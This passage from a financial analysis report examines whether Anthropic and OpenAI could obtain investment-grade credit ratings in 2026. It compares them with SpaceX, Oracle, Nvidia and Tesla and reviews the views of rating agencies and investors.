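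To reach "intermediate", Anthropic would have to earn about $10 billion a year before tax, after covering its $20 billion in rent. A 15-year lease at the same rent would look much worse, because it would add $182 billion to debt and leave a company that broke even owing 9.1 times its EBITDA.

The same arithmetic shows how much the rating depends on the business score. If all $321.4 billion of leases had five-year terms and began at the same time, they would add about $264 billion to debt. The table assumes that Anthropic breaks even after paying the rent and still has its $249 billion of cash.

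| Business score | Does S&P subtract the cash? | Adjusted debt | Debt to EBITDA | Starting grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Yes | $21 billion | 0.3 | BBB or BBB- |
| Weak | No | $270 billion | 4.2 | B+ |

A change of one category in business risk would move the starting grade by four or five notches. The real leases have different lengths and starting dates, Anthropic has signed more since June, and it will spend some of its cash before all the leases begin. But as long as its cash and leases are both this large, S&P's choice between "fair" and "weak" for the business matters more than any likely error in the profit forecast.

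OpenAI would find the financial test harder. Its reported adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter suggests its funds from operations are negative. Unless its cash exceeded its adjusted debt, it would probably be classed as "highly leveraged". A company in that category can receive a starting rating as high as BBB- only if its business is judged excellent.

### What the agencies wrote about AI in 2026

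S&P kept raising its forecasts of AI spending. Earlier in the year it expected the five largest cloud companies to spend about $750 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year by 2029, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. In late August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast more than $1.3 trillion by 2027, partly because S&P had added SpaceX to the group. S&P expected all six companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

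In an outlook dated 3 September, S&P estimated the six companies' spending between 2025 and 2030 at more than $7 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026). That same week, S&P's analysts gave the warning about rising capital spending that Semafor quoted.

According to 鲍's *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* (2026), S&P also complained that none of the six companies had published its return on AI investments. Its analysts therefore had to assume that the companies knew what they were doing and that the spending would eventually pay off. They warned that lenders, guarantors and suppliers had become so entangled that one company's default could hurt many others.

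At a roundtable in London in October, Mark Habib, S&P's head of digital infrastructure, said there were certainly more AI debts than the agency could see, according to *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. But he saw no gap between ratings and risks large enough to require downgrades. He said S&P might change its view if it became clear that companies could not sustain their spending, for example because competition had become too intense.

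These papers and KBRA's *AI Credit* mostly concern the companies that build data centres rather than the AI developers that rent them. *AI Credit* calls the growth of off-balance-sheet commitments an increasingly important consideration for seven large technology companies.

S&P's July report on Oracle comes closer to a judgement of OpenAI, which accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue. S&P wrote that OpenAI's ability to pay depended on raising outside money, on continued enthusiasm for AI and on its models remaining among the best. It also said it was tracking OpenAI's commitments to data-centre operators and chipmakers. After that description, S&P would need a good reason, such as a large share sale, to rate OpenAI investment grade a few months later.

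### The case for investment grade

The best argument for Anthropic is that it has a lot of cash and little conventional debt. Even without any revenue, its $249 billion would cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027 three and a half times. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management quoted by 董, thought the balance sheet supported an investment-grade rating at the current level of debt.

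Growth also helps a company's rating. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July 2026, according to GlobalCapital. S&P emphasizes forecasts, so its analysts would compare debt with the revenue they expect in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic could also slow its spending, because agreements worth about $213.8 billion are cancellable or conditional.

Finally, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, the company could raise a lot of money by selling a small stake. That gives it a much easier way out of financial trouble than most BBB- companies have.

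### The case against

Anthropic has never been through a recession or a slump in demand for AI. Trzcinka said its rating would depend partly on its short operating history, its payment schedule, and its circular relationships with suppliers. Analysts can test a forecast for an established company against what happened in 2008 or 2020, but they would have to guess how quickly Anthropic's customers, most of whom pay by use, would cut back in a downturn.

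It also has little free cash flow for its size. GlobalCapital reports that sceptics doubt the AI developers can break even, because computing costs are rising about as fast as revenue. Anthropic's results are somewhat better, but a lender needs a reliable surplus, and Anthropic's adjusted margin was falling.

Technological change is another risk. Moody's gives the main equipment in a data centre a useful life of four to six years. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that such equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. If better chips arrive early, Anthropic could be paying rent on old ones while a competitor sells the same service for less. GlobalCapital points out that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot already offer cheaper models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models far more than SpaceX depends on any one business.

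Anthropic's suppliers are a problem because they are also investors, lenders and, in some cases, competitors. These few powerful companies have reasons to keep Anthropic in business in good times, but in a slump they might cut their orders, investments and credit all at once.

The two cases are partly about different years. Anthropic's cash should protect it through 2027 and probably 2028, but its heaviest payments fall between October 2027 and the end of 2030. S&P's forecasts usually end two years after the current year. An analyst who stops at 2028 will see a much safer company than one who looks as far as 2030. S&P's rules allow longer forecasts for companies with long investment programmes, and the agency looked as far as fiscal 2029 for Oracle. It would be odd to use a shorter period for Anthropic, whose commitments run to 2045.

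### Would a high share price protect lenders in a downturn?

鲍 suggests that the AI developers' valuations could give rating agencies a margin of safety. The table shows the share of Anthropic that new investors would own if the company raised $100 billion after its valuation fell from $1.5 trillion.

| Fall in share price | Company's value before the sale | New investors' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 billion | 6% |
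| 50% | $750 billion | 12% |
| 80% | $300 billion | 25% |
| 95% | $75 billion | 57% |

An 80% fall would be severe, but the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. On paper, Anthropic could still raise $100 billion for a quarter of the company after an 80% fall.

In practice, the company might not find buyers for new shares. It raised $91.6 billion in its November IPO, when the market was good. In a bad market, it would be trying to raise more while its sales were disappointing, and the suppliers that bought $26 billion of its shares in November would have troubles of their own. Borrowing would also be harder. EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) reports S&P's view that weaker borrowers could lose access to credit markets sooner than others.

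A company can also owe so much that money from new shareholders would mainly rescue its lenders, a problem economists call debt overhang. Suppose a company owes $100 billion and its assets are worth $80 billion. If investors put in $30 billion, the assets are worth $110 billion, but lenders have first claim on $100 billion of that. The new investors would have paid $30 billion for shares worth at most $10 billion, so they would refuse.

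A high share price therefore protects lenders best when trouble affects only one company or arrives slowly, and investors still believe in the company's future. It protects them much less in an industry-wide AI slump, when Anthropic would be most likely to need the money. Cash from shares already sold would still be available in a slump, as long as the company keeps it. An agency could reasonably give Anthropic full credit for the $117.6 billion it raised in November and very little for the rest of its $1.5 trillion valuation.

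## Which comparable companies won investment grade, and how?

SpaceX is the precedent that helps the bankers most. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rated it investment grade six days after it listed, although it was losing money. But the agencies relied heavily on its rocket business, which has few competitors, and its profitable satellite internet service, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has anything similar. S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- despite its steady profit, because of what it owes on data centres, many of which serve OpenAI.

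### How SpaceX got its ratings

In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX lost $4.28 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion. Its free cash flow in 2025 was about minus $14 billion. At the end of March it had $29.1 billion of long-term debt, including a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company plans to replace with bonds or shares. Much of that loan went to pay off high-interest junk debt at Musk's social media and AI companies.

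SpaceX nevertheless appears to have had its ratings before the IPO. On 11 June, the day before trading began, Bloomberg reported that the company was telling investors it had lined up investment-grade ratings from all three main agencies, in a story carried by Treasury & Risk (2026). An agency can give a company a private rating, or informal feedback, without publishing anything. The prospectus also suggests that SpaceX already had a rating, because it says "We aim to maintain an investment-grade credit rating", and a company can only maintain a rating it already has. But this is only an aim, and it wouldn't prevent SpaceX from borrowing so much that its rating fell to junk.

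The agencies published their ratings of SpaceX on 18 June, all with stable outlooks, according to Reuters. S&P's rating was the lowest of the three. The agencies gave many of the same reasons, judging by Mealha's *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high* (2026) and the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *SpaceX獲標普穆迪惠譽投資級評級*.

| Agency | Rating | In SpaceX's favor | Against it |
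|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Baa1 | Leading launch company; growing cash flow from Starlink, its satellite internet service; importance to NASA and the Defense Department | Cost of the AI expansion; years of negative free cash flow; reliance on a new rocket and on Musk |
| Fitch | BBB+ | More than 80% of the mass sent to orbit since 2023; very high barriers to entry; recurring revenue from Starlink and AI computing | Deeply negative free cash flow; Musk's control |
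| S&P | BBB | Solid launch and internet businesses; fairly conservative financial policy | Huge capital needs; weaker competitive position in AI |

Cash was the other part of the case. SpaceX had more than $100 billion on 19 June, a week after the IPO, according to a second Bloomberg story in Treasury & Risk (2026). At the end of September, Fitch counted $89.9 billion of cash and short-term securities against $38 billion of debt, as Moadel (2026) reports in *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease*. Scott (2026), in *Credit Markets Brand Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) And SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCX) As Junk*, puts total liabilities at $65.5 billion. SpaceX could therefore have paid everything on its balance sheet and kept about $24 billion. (Scott gives a higher cash figure, $93.5 billion, but Fitch's is probably more reliable.)

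That cushion is shrinking. After repaying the bridge loan, SpaceX had about $5 billion left from its June bond sale, so it seems to have used around $15 billion of cash in just over three months. Fitch called the negative cash flow "elective", meaning that SpaceX was choosing to spend the money and could stop, according to *SpaceX receives BBB+ rating from Fitch for notes offering*, a short summary of its view. The agencies also noted that SpaceX could sell more shares.

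### How much growth did S&P assume?

S&P expected SpaceX's cash flow to stay negative until 2030 and its debt to reach $132 billion in 2028, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). In June, the company's debt minus its cash was close to zero. Eastmoney's *标普授予SpaceX“BBB”信用评级* (2026) reports that S&P expected debt to peak in 2028 at only 1.2 times EBITDA.

If both forecasts use the same measure of debt, S&P expected EBITDA of about $110 billion in 2028. SpaceX's total annualized revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $19 billion. Even if S&P had yet to subtract $50 billion of cash from the $132 billion, EBITDA would have to reach about $68 billion.

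Starlink alone could hardly produce that much. SpaceX's connectivity revenue, most of which presumably comes from Starlink, was $5.2 billion in the third quarter, up 69% from a year earlier. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $59 billion a year in two years, before costs. S&P therefore seems to have counted on large profits from an AI business that had barely begun to earn revenue. This precedent is the most useful part of the SpaceX case for bankers who want agencies to believe a young company's forecasts.

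Some investors thought the agencies had been generous. Sal Naro, chief investment officer of Coherence Credit Strategies, told Bloomberg that the agencies were giving SpaceX "a lot of leeway" for things that had not yet happened. Naveen Sarma, the lead analyst on the company at S&P, called the meeting that decided the rating one of the more interesting in a 20-year career at S&P.

Part of the AI forecast depended on Anthropic. Moody's cited SpaceX's contracts to supply computing to Anthropic and Google, worth a combined $75 billion, as evidence that the AI business could make money. Davis Hebert, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, thought the two contracts alone would probably have earned SpaceX a high-grade rating. But Anthropic's contract accounts for about $45 billion of the total, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's investment-grade rating therefore depends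 partly on payments from a company that KBRA rates BB+.

SpaceX depends more on AI now than it did in June. AI brought in $7.6 billion of its $14.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter, up from $0.8 billion a year earlier. One customer supplied 35% of all revenue, or about $5.1 billion. Anthropic is a likely candidate, although its contract, at $1.25 billion a month, would account for only $3.75 billion of that. The new revenue helped SpaceX earn a net profit of $4.4 billion in the quarter.

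### SpaceX's first bond sale

SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds on 23 June. Its launch notice the day before, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026), gave no amount, and press reports before pricing ranged from $20 billion to $25 billion. SpaceX (2026) confirmed the final size and terms.

| Bonds due | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0 billion | 5.35% |
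| 2033 | $6.0 billion | 5.65% |
| 2036 | $6.0 billion | 5.875% |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.6% |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.65% |

The bonds have no collateral and pay about $1.46 billion a year in interest, an average of 5.9%. Investors were most interested in the five-year bonds and less interested in the 20- and 30-year bonds, which makes sense given that S&P expected the company to burn cash until 2030.

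SpaceX paid more interest than is normal for a company with its ratings. Its 2036 bonds yielded 1.4 percentage points more than US government bonds, about 0.4 points above the average for BBB debt. An extra 0.4 points on the whole sale would cost SpaceX $100 million a year. Orders peaked at nearly $90 billion but fell to $73 billion by the time the banks set the price. That was 2.9 times the amount on offer, compared with an average of about four times for other investment-grade sales in 2026.

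By 25 June, two days after the sale, investors in the bonds had paper losses of about $305 million, or 1.2% of the amount sold, relative to government bonds. One large dealer was quoting the 2056 bonds at a spread as much as 0.28 percentage points wider than at issue, according to Bloomberg's report in Advisor Perspectives (2026). For a 30-year bond paying 6.65%, that means a price fall of roughly 3.6%, or $36 on each $1,000. Spreads on comparable bonds that Nvidia had sold earlier in the month had widened by only 0.08 points.

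Traders told Bloomberg that they couldn't recall another recent deal weakening so sharply. Some blamed short-term buyers who had hoped to resell at a profit, and hedge funds may have added to the selling. SpaceX's shares had also lost more than $600 billion of market value since the IPO. The price fell despite three investment-grade ratings, but this doesn't prove that investors had changed their minds about whether SpaceX would repay.

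SpaceX's next large borrowing cost more. In October it agreed to lease about $40 billion of Nvidia chips from an entity managed by Apollo. *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported expected interest rates of about 7.75% on the safer part of the debt, which has chips as collateral, and 8.3% on the lowest-rated part. Four days later, *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt* (Hoffman, 2026) reported a rate of up to 8.75% on the most expensive part, about two percentage points above the highest rate on SpaceX's June bonds. The two deals have different structures, so not all of the increase reflects a change in SpaceX's credit. Fitch kept SpaceX's rating at BBB+ because its forecasts already included the computing capacity.

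Anthropic's North Star financing and the SpaceX lease both came out on 26 October. Blackstone expects to earn more than 10% on its junior debt in North Star. SpaceX's riskiest lenders accepted perhaps 1.5 percentage points less, and reports of its deal mention no outside guarantor like Broadcom. The comparison is rough, but it gives some idea of what a rating might be worth to Anthropic in the same nervous market.

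### Oracle's fall to BBB-

S&P cut Oracle's rating on 9 July because it was worried about how much more Oracle would have to borrow and about the leases it had signed on data centres that were not yet open. Oracle had no trouble covering its interest at the time. It earns more than $20 billion of operating profit a year, and its interest expense was $1.4 billion in the quarter to the end of August. At that rate, its profit covers its interest about three and a half times.

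Oracle had $155.9 billion of debt at the end of August and $36.4 billion of cash, according to Scott. Its free cash flow in the year to May 2026 was minus $23.7 billion. It also paid $5.8 billion in dividends, so it needed nearly $30 billion from lenders, shareholders or its own reserves. Oracle plans to spend another $90 billion to $95 billion on long-lived assets in the current year. Its finance chief declined to say when free cash flow would turn positive.

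Oracle's latest quarter probably looks better than the business is. Free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion after $28.5 billion of capital spending, so operations brought in about $23 billion, while revenue was only $19.35 billion. A company can't normally collect more than it sells, so customers had probably paid for a lot of computing in advance. Oracle will have to provide that computing later without receiving the cash again.

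In return for this spending, Oracle had an order book of $664 billion in contracted future revenue at the end of August, more than eight years of sales at the current pace. OpenAI's half of the order book, roughly $320 billion in July, is about four times Oracle's current annual revenue.

If OpenAI buys everything it has ordered, Oracle's debts should shrink relative to its earnings. If it doesn't, Oracle's older software business could help pay the rent and interest, but that business shrank by 3% in the latest quarter.

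Investors had begun to worry long before the downgrade. One measure of their worry is the price of a credit default swap, a contract in which the buyer pays a yearly fee and is compensated if a borrower defaults. Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) put the annual fee for five-year protection on Oracle at 0.80% of the insured debt in November 2025. In July 2026 it reached 2.12%, then a record, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). By 25 November it was 3.77%, or $377,000 a year to insure $10 million of bonds.

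The fee gives a rough estimate of the chance of default. If lenders lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default, a fee of 3.77% would cover expected losses when the chance of default is about 6.3% a year, or 27% over five years. The table applies the same arithmetic to SpaceX and to average spreads for BBB and BB companies in late 2025, a calm period.

| | Fee or spread | Implied chance of default within five years |
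|---|---|---|
| Average BBB company, late 2025 | 1.0% | 8% |
| Average BB company, late 2025 | 1.8% | 14% |
| SpaceX, 25 November 2026 | 2.96% | 22% |
| Oracle, 25 November 2026 | 3.77% | 27% |

These percentages are too high to be forecasts, because investors demand extra payment for bearing risk. About 1.5% of BBB companies have actually defaulted over five years, compared with the 8% shown here. The percentages are more useful for comparing rows. The trade publication International Financing Review said that the November prices implied junk ratings for both companies, and the table supports this, although spreads on ordinary BB debt had probably risen since 2025 too. The agencies had not followed the swap market. Swap prices respond within hours to fear and to a shortage of sellers, while agencies try not to react to a single bad month.

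### Why would the bankers ask for Oracle's grade?

A borrower that might not qualify for investment grade would naturally ask for the lowest investment-grade rating, because a higher one would save some interest but be much harder to get. The bankers' target therefore doesn't mean that they think Anthropic or OpenAI resembles Oracle.

Two very different companies can also legitimately reach the same grade, because S&P's method allows a strong business to offset weak finances, or the reverse. Oracle's proven business could offset its heavy debt, and Anthropic's large cash holdings could offset its unproven business. A reader can't tell from the letter grade alone whether a company's weakness is in its business or its finances.

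S&P rates Oracle BBB- and has treated OpenAI's ability to pay as one of Oracle's main risks. Giving OpenAI the same grade would be awkward, because it would imply that OpenAI was about as likely to repay its debts as Oracle, which also has its software customers to rely on. That is possible, since Oracle carries heavy debts and OpenAI may have much less. But S&P would have to explain why it had worried so much about a customer as safe as Oracle itself. A well-funded OpenAI would also strengthen Oracle's credit, so S&P could reasonably become more confident in both at once.

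### Nvidia and Tesla took much longer

Moody's first rated Nvidia almost a decade ago, when the company had been public for 16 years. It gave Nvidia a Baa1, the same grade SpaceX received in its first week. Nvidia then had more than $1 billion of free cash flow and fairly little debt. It probably went unrated for so long because it had little need to borrow, not because Moody's had refused to rate it.

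The agencies, by contrast, rated Tesla speculative grade for years before S&P raised it to investment grade in 2022 and Moody's followed in early 2023. Tesla already had a public rating and wanted a better one, so its delay is evidence of how the agencies viewed its credit. In June 2026 Moody's still rated Tesla Baa3, two notches below SpaceX. Musk called Tesla's rating "ridiculously low".

| | Time from IPO to investment grade | Free cash flow when it got there | Likely reason for the wait |
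|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Six days | Negative; about minus $14 billion the year before | No wait |
| Nvidia | About 16 years | More than $1 billion | Little need to borrow |
| Tesla | About 12 years | About $7.6 billion in 2022 | Agencies held it at speculative grade |

Unlike Nvidia in its early years, Anthropic needs to borrow now, and its bankers have reportedly been asking for the rating since September. If the three agencies still haven't published one by the time Anthropic wants to sell bonds, its case would be closer to Tesla's than to Nvidia's.

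### What Anthropic and OpenAI share with these companies

| | SpaceX | Oracle | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarterly revenue | $14.6 billion | $19.4 billion | $17.0 billion | $10 billion (reported) |
| Cash and short-term investments | $89.9 billion | $36.4 billion | About $249 billion | Not public |
| Known debt | $38 billion | $155.9 billion | $6.2 billion of convertible notes, plus any notes issued for chip rent | Not public |
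| Recent free cash flow | Negative | Negative | About $3.4 billion in the first half | Probably negative |
| Large business outside AI | Rockets and satellite internet | Databases and business software | None | None |

SpaceX's greatest financial strength is the large amount of cash it raised in a recent share sale. Anthropic also raised cash in a recent share sale and has far more of it than SpaceX. Anthropic had positive free cash flow in the first half of 2026, while SpaceX did not. An agency that accepted SpaceX's cash as protection for lenders would find it hard to ignore Anthropic's.

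But Anthropic's spending is less "elective" than SpaceX's. It has signed roughly $680 billion of agreements that it can't easily end, so it couldn't protect its rating just by building less. In this respect it looks more like Oracle, which has similar revenue and has also promised hundreds of billions of dollars in rent on capacity that has yet to open. Oracle has steadier profit to pay that rent, though Anthropic has more cash.

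Neither AI developer has an equivalent of SpaceX's launch business. Fitch thought new competitors would struggle to enter that market within the period its rating covers. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, and several companies sell similar models. But S&P's low opinion of SpaceX's AI business doesn't necessarily apply to Anthropic, which is much further along in selling AI than SpaceX was in June.

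MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) reports posts in which Musk credited the October deal to SpaceX's rating and its rocket and satellite income. He said debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue independent of AI data centres. Musk competes with those companies, and his claim was too strong. A day later, Anthropic's financiers announced the $63 billion North Star deal. But most of that money came from lenders who had Broadcom's guarantee, and Broadcom has a large business outside AI.

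SpaceX had reportedly arranged its ratings before it listed and mentioned its investment-grade aim in the prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus contains almost nothing about ratings, and more than two weeks after its listing none of the three agencies had published one. This is weak evidence that Anthropic lacked a private investment-grade rating when it filed, since a company may have other reasons not to disclose one.

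Like SpaceX, OpenAI is losing money, but it doesn't yet have a public listing or a known large cash reserve to cover its losses. An IPO as large as SpaceX's, which raised about $86 billion, would cover OpenAI's operating losses for roughly two years at the rate reported for the third quarter.

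## What have agencies and investors concluded so far?

The two smaller agencies that have graded Anthropic or its debt put it one or two notches below investment grade. Most investors cited in the press expect Moody's, S&P and Fitch to rate it about the same, but none of the three has published a rating. OpenAI has no known rating from any established agency, although S&P has described it as a risk to Oracle's credit.

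| Date in 2026 | Who | View | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June (reported in October) | KBRA | Anthropic BB+, stable outlook | Issued rating of the company |
| 9 July | S&P | OpenAI a "key credit risk" for Oracle | Comment in a report on another company |
| Until October | Blackstone | Anthropic investment grade by year-end | Forecast |
| 13 October | AIR Platforms, a start-up | Anthropic BBB, OpenAI BB+ | Model estimates made without full accounts |
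| October | KBRA | North Star's junior debt BB+, positive outlook | Issued rating of one debt |
| October | Morningstar DBRS | North Star's junior debt BB | Issued rating of one debt |
| 27 October | Tony Trzcinka, Impax | Anthropic's current debt level supports investment grade | One investor's opinion |
| 30 October | Blackstone | Anthropic more likely in the BB range or above | Forecast |
| 23 November | Managers of large bond funds | Anthropic in the BB range | Forecast |

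### KBRA's rating in June

KBRA gave Anthropic a BB+ rating shortly before the Big Sky chip financing closed. The rating stayed private until mid-October, when the Financial Times reported on documents it had obtained. According to EconoTimes, BB on KBRA's scale means low quality with a moderate risk of loss, and the plus sign puts Anthropic at the top of that category.

Broadcom's guarantee did not cover Big Sky's junior lenders, who depended on Anthropic to pay its rent, so KBRA needed to assess Anthropic itself. This is probably why 许 describes the BB+ as a rating of both the company and the $4.4 billion junior layer.

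Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue and adjusted operating income, its annualized revenue for the first quarter, and an internal forecast for the second. It did not provide free cash flow or EBITDA, so KBRA's analysts had to estimate both. They also lacked the detailed terms of up to $42 billion in convertible notes that Anthropic could issue to Broadcom in place of chip rent.

The missing EBITDA was probably a smaller problem than the missing free cash flow. Analysts can estimate EBITDA mainly by adding depreciation back to adjusted operating income, and Anthropic's depreciation was probably modest because it rents most of its equipment. Free cash flow is harder to estimate because it also depends on when customers pay and how much the company pays suppliers in advance.

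The missing cash figures would probably have helped Anthropic. Its free cash flow for the first half was about $3.4 billion, and its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion was 6% above the $10.9 billion it had forecast. The Broadcom notes would probably have counted against it, since their 9% interest adds to the debt every quarter.

KBRA then used what the Financial Times called a risk score instead of a full financial model. Press accounts don't list what went into the score. In general, a scoring method grades a company on features such as its size, market position, profits and debt, and converts the result into a letter rating. A full model projects revenue, costs and debt payments year by year, then repeats the projections with worse assumptions.

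A score is a reasonable way to compare companies when there is little data, but it can't show when a company would run out of money. This is a serious limitation for Anthropic, whose heaviest payments fall between late 2027 and the end of 2030.

The rating is also out of date. Anthropic has since raised $117.6 billion by selling shares, and agreements it signed or amended after June added about $245 billion to its commitments. The BB+ is good evidence that KBRA thought Anthropic was close to investment grade in June, but much weaker evidence of what an agency with the full accounts would decide now.

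### The ratings of North Star's junior debt

In October, KBRA gave a BB+ rating to the junior debt in North Star, Anthropic's second chip financing, and Morningstar DBRS rated it BB. These ratings apply only to this debt, but they still depend heavily on Anthropic's credit because Broadcom does not guarantee the debt.

KBRA's outlook on this debt was positive, compared with stable for the Big Sky deal four months earlier, according to 高. A one-notch upgrade would make the debt investment grade.

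KBRA improved its outlook for Anthropic despite being worried about commitments like Anthropic's. In August it had warned about the off-balance-sheet obligations of seven large technology companies, whose capital spending it put at 2.4 times the level of late 2024. Anthropic was quickly adding to its own obligations at the time. KBRA hasn't publicly explained the new outlook, but Anthropic's strong second quarter and coming share sale are plausible reasons.

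Morningstar DBRS's lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that it thinks less of Anthropic than KBRA does. It may privately rate the company BB+ and have taken off a notch because junior lenders are second in line for repayment, or it may rate the company itself BB.

An upgrade from KBRA alone would not help American life insurers that own the debt, because they must use the lower of the two grades.

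### What Anthropic's prospectus contains about ratings

董 reports that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October contains almost nothing about a target rating. SpaceX, by contrast, had stated in its prospectus that it aimed to stay investment grade. Anthropic mentions ratings mainly when describing its credit line, where they affect the interest rate and collateral.

A company may leave out a debt target for ordinary reasons. If it announces one and misses it, shareholders may complain or sue, and a target also makes it harder to borrow freely later. Anthropic was selling shares at the time, not bonds. It could still publish a debt limit before its first bond sale, when it would be more useful to lenders.

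Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might seek more funding sooner than expected. This matters to lenders, but fast-growing companies often include such warnings, so this one shouldn't count for much.

Anthropic expects to spend more cash than it brings in for some time, although its free cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. It expects to pay for infrastructure before the new computing capacity brings in revenue, and it predicts "a significant use of net cash" in both its operations and its investments, EconoTimes reports.

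When S&P's analysts expect a company to have negative cash flow, they generally leave out its past years, so the cash Anthropic generated before 2026 might not count directly. Anthropic's strong growth could still support their forecasts.

### Blackstone's change of forecast

For several months Blackstone told its investment partners that it expected Anthropic to have an investment-grade rating by the end of 2026. On 30 October the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Blackstone was now telling investors in North Star that a rating "in the BB range or above" was more likely.

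Blackstone reportedly made the change because of guidance from the main rating agencies. This third-hand account is the closest thing to a public view of Anthropic from Moody's, S&P or Fitch. Anthropic, Blackstone, S&P and the two smaller agencies declined to comment to the Financial Times, and Moody's and Fitch did not reply.

The new forecast of "BB or above" did not rule out investment grade, although according to the same account, Blackstone expected a rating in the upper part of the junk range. The forecast was also for the rating Anthropic would get soon after listing, so an agency could start at BB+ and upgrade the company a year later.

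Blackstone had a financial reason to be optimistic. It had committed $9 billion from its funds to North Star's junior debt and planned to sell the remaining $9 billion or so to other investors. Buyers who expected an upgrade would probably have accepted a lower yield. If the debt has an average life of about three years, a yield one percentage point lower would raise its price by about 2.5%, or $225 million on $9 billion.

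A seller is more believable when it lowers its own forecast than when it raises it. But Blackstone may have had little choice, because if it had learned that its earlier forecast was probably wrong and kept quiet, buyers could have accused it of misleading them.

The reports don't identify which agencies gave the guidance, or how many. If only one agency's guidance was discouraging, it would matter less, because investment-grade ratings from the other two would satisfy both Bloomberg's index rule and the banks' test for releasing collateral.

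After the report, US technology shares fell to their lowest point of the day, and the Nasdaq 100 closed 3.5% lower. But the market had already dropped sharply because results from Amazon and Intel had increased doubts about the AI boom. Anthropic had not yet listed, so it had no share price from which to judge the effect of the rating news. Less than three weeks later it sold its shares above the expected price range, which suggests that the prospect of a junk rating did not discourage many buyers.

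### Bond investors after the IPO

On 23 November, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading, The Wall Street Journal reported that managers of large bond funds expected a rating in the BB range, even though the IPO had gone well. Investors had expected the IPO to raise about $100 billion, and Anthropic received $117.6 billion from the IPO and the private share sale together. The agencies had probably allowed for a large share sale in their guidance, so the extra $17.6 billion alone was unlikely to change their minds.

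One manager, Craig Manchuck of Osterweis Capital Management, seems to have misunderstood Anthropic's obligations. Radar Digital quotes him asking how to price a company that had committed to spending $900 billion "over the next two years". The payments run to 2045, and those for the first two years total around $190 billion.

If many bond managers have made the same mistake, investors may be too pessimistic about Anthropic, and the agencies' analysts, who will work from the actual schedule, could judge its credit more favorably. But one remark is weak evidence that the mistake is common, and $190 billion is a lot for a company with annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter.

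The final prospectus also links about $186.2 billion of the commitments to agreements that are conditional or that one side can end, a less favorable figure than the $213.8 billion in the 2 November version. If the two figures measure the same thing, the commitments that are harder to exit rose from about $682 billion to $715 billion in a few weeks.

The bond managers' view isn't independent of Blackstone's. They had probably seen the reports of 30 October, and some may have heard the new forecast directly. They also have a financial interest, since a fund that plans to buy a company's bonds earns more if the market considers them risky.

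Tony Trzcinka, who manages investment-grade portfolios at Impax, disagreed in October. He thought Anthropic's balance sheet supported an investment-grade rating at its debt level at the time. The figures available to him showed $6.2 billion of convertible notes and $112.4 billion of cash. The share sale has since strengthened his case.

But Trzcinka did not predict that the agencies would agree with him. He called Anthropic's future obligations enormous and said the rating would depend on how the agencies viewed them. He and the more pessimistic managers could agree on the figures and differ only on how much weight to give today's cash against payments due in 2028 or 2030. He is the only investor named in press accounts of Anthropic's rating who argues for investment grade, although Blackstone expected an investment-grade rating until the autumn.

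### What is known of OpenAI's position

S&P's July report on Oracle is the closest thing to an agency's public view of OpenAI. S&P was concerned that if OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would be left with a huge amount of data-centre capacity it could not fill, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use more of their spare capacity themselves. But S&P thought OpenAI's failure would badly damage their balance sheets too, according to 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*.

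S&P was describing how much harm a failure would do, not how likely one is. PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026) reports that S&P gave Oracle's new BBB- rating a stable outlook. That is some indirect evidence that S&P did not expect OpenAI, Oracle's largest customer, to default within the next year or two. But OpenAI could be unlikely to default that soon and still fall well short of investment grade, since only about 6% of even BB companies default within five years.

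In July, Fitch named a fall in AI markets as one of the top risks to credit worldwide, according to The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says*. The four largest cloud companies were on course to spend about $700 billion a year, more than their businesses were bringing in. If AI revenue arrives late, companies that borrowed to cover the difference will have more trouble repaying.

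Despite that warning, Fitch might still give OpenAI or Anthropic an investment-grade rating. It gave SpaceX one in June and kept it in October, three months after the warning, even though SpaceX was spending heavily on AI.

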